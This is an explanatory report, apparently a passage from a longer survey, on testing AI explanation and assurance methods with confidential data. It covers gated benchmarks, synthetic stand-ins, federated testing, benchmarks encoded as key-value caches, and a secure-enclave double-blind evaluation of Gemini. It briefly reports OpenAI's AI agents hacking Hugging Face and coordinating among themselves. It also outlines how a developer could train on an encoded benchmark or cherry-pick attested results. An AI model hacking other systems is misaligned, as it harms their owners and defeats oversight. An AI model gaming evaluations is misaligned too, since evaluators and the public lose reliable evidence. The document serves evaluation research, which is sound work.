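An agreement doesn't physically stop anyone from copying the data. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that even gated benchmarks can reach training data indirectly, such as through datasets derived from them. Approval to use the data also doesn't mean it suits the purpose. MIMIC-CXR comes mainly from the emergency department of one hospital, so a method that works well on it may do worse on patients elsewhere.

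Sourlos and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in restricted data, because vendors of medical AI may have trained their products on the public datasets, which would inflate their scores on those datasets. They suggest establishing a baseline on open data and then testing on a restricted dataset that was not used in development. They also suggest limiting the number of attempts or drawing different cases each time.

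*MedBench v4* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI, withholds only the correct answers, which never leave its server. The platform either sends random questions to a model over an encrypted connection or lets users download questions and upload the model's answers. A test of attribution methods could work the same way, with developers downloading scans and uploading heat maps while the outlines of the lesions stay on the server. This would protect the test but not the patients' privacy, because their scans would still leave the hospital.

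*Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2018) describes a plan in which developers would submit their models to a platform, which would run them on secret data and return only the results. The EXACT prototype tests attribution methods the same way.

### Synthetic and public stand-ins

A data holder can also publish artificial records that resemble the real ones. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) give an example from Britain's National Physical Laboratory in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They trained a generative model on data about bank customers, some of whom had left the bank, to produce similar records. Then they compared the share of men and women in each group.

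| Customers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Real, left the bank | 44% | 56% |
| Real, stayed | 57% | 43% |
| Synthetic, left the bank | 43% | 57% |
| Synthetic, stayed | 56% | 44% |

The odds ratio compares a woman's odds of leaving with a man's:

$$\text{real: } \frac{56/44}{43/57} \approx 1.69 \qquad \text{synthetic: } \frac{57/43}{44/56} \approx 1.69$$

A fairness test of this gap alone would therefore give nearly the same result on both datasets. Adel and colleagues also treat the agreement as a sign that the gap is more than an easily fixed imbalance. The synthetic data can't support that conclusion, because the generator learned the gap from the same customers. They themselves write that generated records contain only the structure the model found in its training data.

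Agreement between the synthetic and real data on one pair of columns is also weak evidence that other methods will give similar results on both. An attribution depends on how all the features vary together, and a generator can reproduce the gender gap while losing the relationship between a customer's age and bank balance. Two of the synthetic customers printed in the report have the same estimated salary, 11.58, which looks like an artefact of the generator. Rare cases are especially hard to reproduce, since the generator may have only three examples of a given kind of customer to learn from.

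The data holder could check whether synthetic records are a good substitute for the real ones by running several methods on both and publishing the two sets of scores. If the methods ranked in the same order on both, outsiders would have a reason to trust tests on the synthetic records, at least for similar methods. They would still have to trust the holder's report of the scores on the real records.

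The alternative is to use somebody else's public data. The evidence on whether results carry over comes from medical models and is mixed. Sourlos and colleagues cite one study in which algorithms for finding lung nodules, trained partly on the public LUNA16 scans, still performed well on scans from another source. In a second study, chest X-ray classifiers did worse for some groups of patients on data from a different place and time. In a third, a fracture-detection model's overall performance held up on outside data, but an audit found unexpectedly many errors on unusual cases, such as patients with Paget's disease, which deforms the bones.

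The third case shows a risk of testing assurance methods on substitute data. A tool can perform well on average on public data and still miss the faults that are common in a particular hospital. Synthetic images with a known explanation, such as the tetrominoes, don't solve this problem, because they aren't designed to resemble hospital scans.

A stand-in can mislead even if the tool behaves identically on both kinds of data. Suppose a tool detects 90% of biased credit models and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones. If half the models in the public test are biased, 90% of its alarms are justified. If only one in 100 models at real banks is biased, the share falls to

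$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%$$

The tester should publish the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that a bank can work out what share of alarms would be correct in its own circumstances.

### Federated testing, where the method travels to the data

In federated testing, the data stays with its holder, who runs the test program locally. MedPerf, an open platform from MLCommons, does this for medical AI models. Benchmark organisers package the software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any computer. Each hospital converts its records to the required format with a preparation program written for the benchmark, then runs the evaluation on its own machines.

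*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) compares MedPerf with platforms for training models and identifies some practical limits of MedPerf. Researchers cannot explore a hospital's data beforehand to check whether it suits their question, and the hospital's own staff have to run the benchmark. The preparation programs only partly correct for differences in how hospitals record the same thing.

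MedPerf tests models, but organisers could also use it to test an attribution method by putting the method and a classifier in the container. The hospital would run both on its scans, compare the heat maps with outlines drawn by its doctors, and return a score. Outsiders could read the code and run it on their own scans, but they could not tell whether the doctors had outlined the right regions. Sourlos and colleagues note that nobody can check images and labels centrally in a federated system, so their quality becomes "the sole responsibility" of the institution that provides them.

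For fairness tests, the result also depends on what each hospital returns. Suppose a diagnostic model has the following error rates at two hospitals:

| | Women | Error rate | Men | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 10% | 200 | 10% |
| Hospital B | 200 | 30% | 800 | 30% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 14% | 1,000 | 26% |

Each hospital would correctly report no gap between women and men, although the combined gap is 12 percentage points. The combined gap comes entirely from where the patients were treated, which may or may not be what the tester wants to measure. The organisers can detect this gap only if the hospitals return the number of patients and errors for each sex. But these counts can reveal information about individual patients. If a hospital has only one patient in a group, the group's error rate shows whether the model was wrong about that person.

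Federated testing protects patients' data, but it gives the hospital a copy of the model, which a vendor may be unwilling to hand over. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) describes a cryptographic method that lets a hospital and a vendor compute the model's predictions together. The method reveals nothing about the scans to the vendor and only the model's predictions to the hospital. The paper reports the first evaluation of this technique on medical data from several institutions.

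A hospital that receives only predictions cannot use explanation methods that need gradients. LIME would still work, but if it used 1,500 altered copies of each image, as in the silhouette tests, the hospital and the vendor would have to run the encrypted computation 1,500 times for every heat map.

### Release in a form meant to resist training

In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed publishing benchmark questions in a form that language models can answer but not learn from. When a transformer, the usual type of language model, reads a question, it turns each token into lists of numbers called keys and values, and stores them in a cache. It can then write an answer using only this cache and the internal state at the last token, without the text of the question. In normal training, however, the model processes the text itself.

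For a question of $t$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, the publisher would therefore release

$$\Big(\{K^{(l)}_{1:t},\, V^{(l)}_{1:t}\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h^{(L-1)}_t,\; Y\Big)$$

where $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, $h$ is the state of the last token in the next-to-last layer, and $Y$ is the correct answer in plain text. Al-Lawati and colleagues set three conditions for such a dataset:

- Recovering the original text must be too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile.
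- A model must give about the same answers as it would to the original questions.
- It must be possible to translate the numbers for use in other models.

The third condition is necessary because each model has its own internal code. The publisher would encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model, and other developers would calculate a translation from the anchor's code to their own model's. Storage is a smaller obstacle. The cache for 100,000 tokens of a small Llama model takes up 50 gigabytes, but Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes.

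They don't report testing any models on an encoded benchmark, so it isn't known how much the encoding would distort the scores. They suggest encoding some existing benchmarks and comparing scores on the encoded and plain-text versions, which would be a sensible first step.

The protection also looks weaker than they suggest. They acknowledge earlier research that recovered text from caches, though the attacks worked much less well on many newer model designs. It may be easier to instruct the model to repeat the question, since a model that can answer a question from its cache can probably also follow that instruction. Because the answers are public, a developer could also train on the test without seeing the text of the questions, by loading the cache, measuring the probability the model assigns to each word of the correct answer, and adjusting the model to raise those probabilities. The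 format would keep questions out of ordinary web collections, so it protects against accidental contamination rather than cheating.

Confidential records raise concerns beyond accidental leaks, and Al-Lawati and colleagues agree that benchmarks made from users' data may need stronger guarantees. One option is to withhold the anchor model and let its owner encode the questions. The researchers exclude multi-turn conversations and tasks in which an AI agent's actions change what happens next.

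Most methods for assurance and explanation could not use such a release. A prompt-injection detector that takes text as input cannot process another model's cache. An attribution method could assign importance to the cache's entries, but without the words nobody could judge whether the explanation made sense.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

Anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to show the company the questions, as the M-GATE team did. The company could avoid this by giving the evaluator a copy of the model, but would risk losing its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a credible test has to protect both sides, and that earlier work had concentrated on protecting the model's owner. Google DeepMind, several partners and the non-profit OpenMined have now tried to protect both sides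 with a secure enclave. Google announced the pilot on 27 August 2026, and Trask and colleagues released a technical report on it the same day.

An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into a chip. In a process called attestation, the chip uses these numbers to sign a fingerprint of all the software it has loaded, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip. A temporary key encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and disappears when the enclave stops. The company that owns the computer therefore cannot read the data or secretly swap the software unless it colludes with the manufacturer.

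This protects one user from a cloud company, but a double-blind test has two users who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues compare them to two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires can agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and enter their figures. The problem is harder when the program must also stay secret. A model's owner doesn't want to show all of the model's code, and an evaluator may not want to show how it scores the answers.

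The procedure works as follows:

1. The model's owner provides a mock interface, which accepts the same kind of input as the real model and returns the same kind of output. The evaluator uses it to write and try out the test program. If the model has a standard interface, the parties can skip this step.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other privileges.
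3. Each party requests the signed fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed on. The request includes a new random number, so that nobody can answer it with an old report.
4. Both parties upload their material over encrypted connections. The owner sends the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator sends the prompts and the test code. Either can black out parts of the code.
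5. Each party reviews the other's code. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The code runs only if both parties approve it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand. It then shuts down.

The list of approved operations works because even a secret program is built from ordinary ones, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices, and the secret is how the program combines them. Without knowing what the hidden code calculates, the evaluator can therefore still know that it cannot send out the prompts.

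OpenMined had tried an earlier version in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The participants needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the computation and run it, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The researcher could still see the model's architecture, which many companies would not accept.

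In the 2026 pilot, the model's parameters and the test prompts were actually confidential. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast commercial model from Google DeepMind, ran on a single NVIDIA H100 processor in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's responses, and its own staff graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the two evaluators could not see the model's parameters.

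The paper describes the setup but gives no scores. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public therefore learned that such a test is possible, but not how safe the model is.

### What the evaluators still had to trust

In Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say the partners can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' material stays private. Trask and colleagues are more cautious and name three gaps.

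First, Google found it too much work to run Gemini using only open-source components, so some proprietary code remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Second, outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its source code, because Google builds it with private signing keys. A matching fingerprint therefore proved that the enclave was running Google's official version, but independent experts could not confirm that this version came from the published code. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

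These gaps matter more together than separately. In this pilot, Google owned the model, the cloud and the verification service, and it was also the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. The usual case for an enclave depends on the cloud company having no interest in the data. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect because it ran in Microsoft's cloud, with attestation by Microsoft and NVIDIA. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts in the pilot, and doing so would have been much harder than reading them in an ordinary log, but AVERI's confidence still depended partly on Google's good faith.

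The paper's 30 authors all work for organisations that took part, and half list Google as an affiliation. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, said the organisation took no payment for the work. According to MINT Research, AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from the leading AI companies but accept free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

The technique probably adds little computation. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, although this figure comes from NVIDIA's measurements and not from the pilot. Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort. The largest models need many processors at once, and the team has not yet extended the system to a cluster.

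### Whether an enclave could test explanation methods

None of these pilots tested an explanation method. Many explanation methods need a model's gradients or internal activity, which companies rarely let outsiders see. Inside an enclave, a method could run next to the model and use these internals without the method's developer seeing them. The approved list would have to include functions for calculating gradients, which are standard in the open-source libraries.

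The output is a bigger problem, because an explanation can give away the secrets on both sides. Take a credit model that adds up weighted features, and explain it with Input × Gradient. The importance of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x_i w_i$$

where $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $w_i$ is the model's weight. Suppose the weight for age is 0.03 and the explanation gives age an importance of 1.2. The model's owner knows the weight, so it can divide 1.2 by 0.03 and learn that the applicant is 40. The bank knows the applicant's age, so it can divide 1.2 by 40 and learn the weight. A single explanation is enough to reveal every non-zero feature to one side and the corresponding weights to the other.

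Explanations of a large neural network would be much harder to decode, and it is unclear how much they would reveal. But the research on recovering text from caches shows that a model's internal activity can contain enough information to reconstruct the input, so it would be unwise to assume that heat maps are safe just because they look vague.

One solution is to score the explanations inside the enclave and release only the average score. A hospital could upload its scans with the doctors' outlines, a company could upload its classifier, and a developer could upload its attribution method. The enclave would then calculate how much of the importance in the method's heat maps fell inside the doctors' outlines, and might report an average of 60%. This would require three parties to approve the code instead of two.

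Even averages can leak if someone may run the test repeatedly. If $A_{100}$ is the average score for 100 patients and $A_{99}$ is the average after removing one of them, the missing patient's score is

$$100\,A_{100} - 99\,A_{99}$$

The approved list controls how code behaves inside the enclave, but it doesn't limit what the parties can work out from the results. To prevent that, the parties would also have to fix the set of patients in advance and limit the number of runs, or add a little random noise to each result.

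Releasing only averages would also hide faults in individual items, such as a lesion that a doctor outlined wrongly. The hospital could reduce this problem by letting a few approved researchers inspect a random sample of scans and heat maps on its premises.

Tests of assurance methods would be easier, since their results are usually short. According to NTIA, an evaluator may need personal data about applicants when checking for discriminatory loan recommendations. A bank could upload its credit models and applicants' records to an enclave, and a vendor could upload its fairness tool, which could use the data without the vendor seeing it. A regulator could add models with planted biases, and the enclave would need to release only how many of those biases the tool found and how often it raised a false alarm.

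### Why access alone is not evidence

Several leading AI companies called in 2026 for outside evaluators to work inside their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the difficulty with this in its title and discusses how to make the results useful. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the same month, sets out what its more than 100 signatories consider necessary. They hold that evaluators should have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, findings, kind of access and the terms of the evaluation.

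The terms of access can limit what outside researchers study, as a recent investigation shows. After AI agents from OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' communications from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, according to MINT Research. Even with unusually deep access, they could not produce evidence on that question. The researchers stated the exclusion, so readers know not to treat the report as an answer to it.

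When a method is tested on closed data, an attestation report can show that a particular program ran on a particular file, but not that the file contained suitable cases, that the labels were right or that the metric measured anything useful. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust the results. For an enclave test of a fairness tool, that would include the number and origin of the credit models, how the testers planted the biases, the threshold for an alarm, and both error rates with their margins of error, none of which would identify an applicant.

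The parties should also agree before the run to publish the result, whatever it is. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the parties choose in advance who receives the result, and they can choose one party alone. A vendor that is the only recipient could test its tool at ten banks and announce only the two best scores, with a valid attestation report for each.
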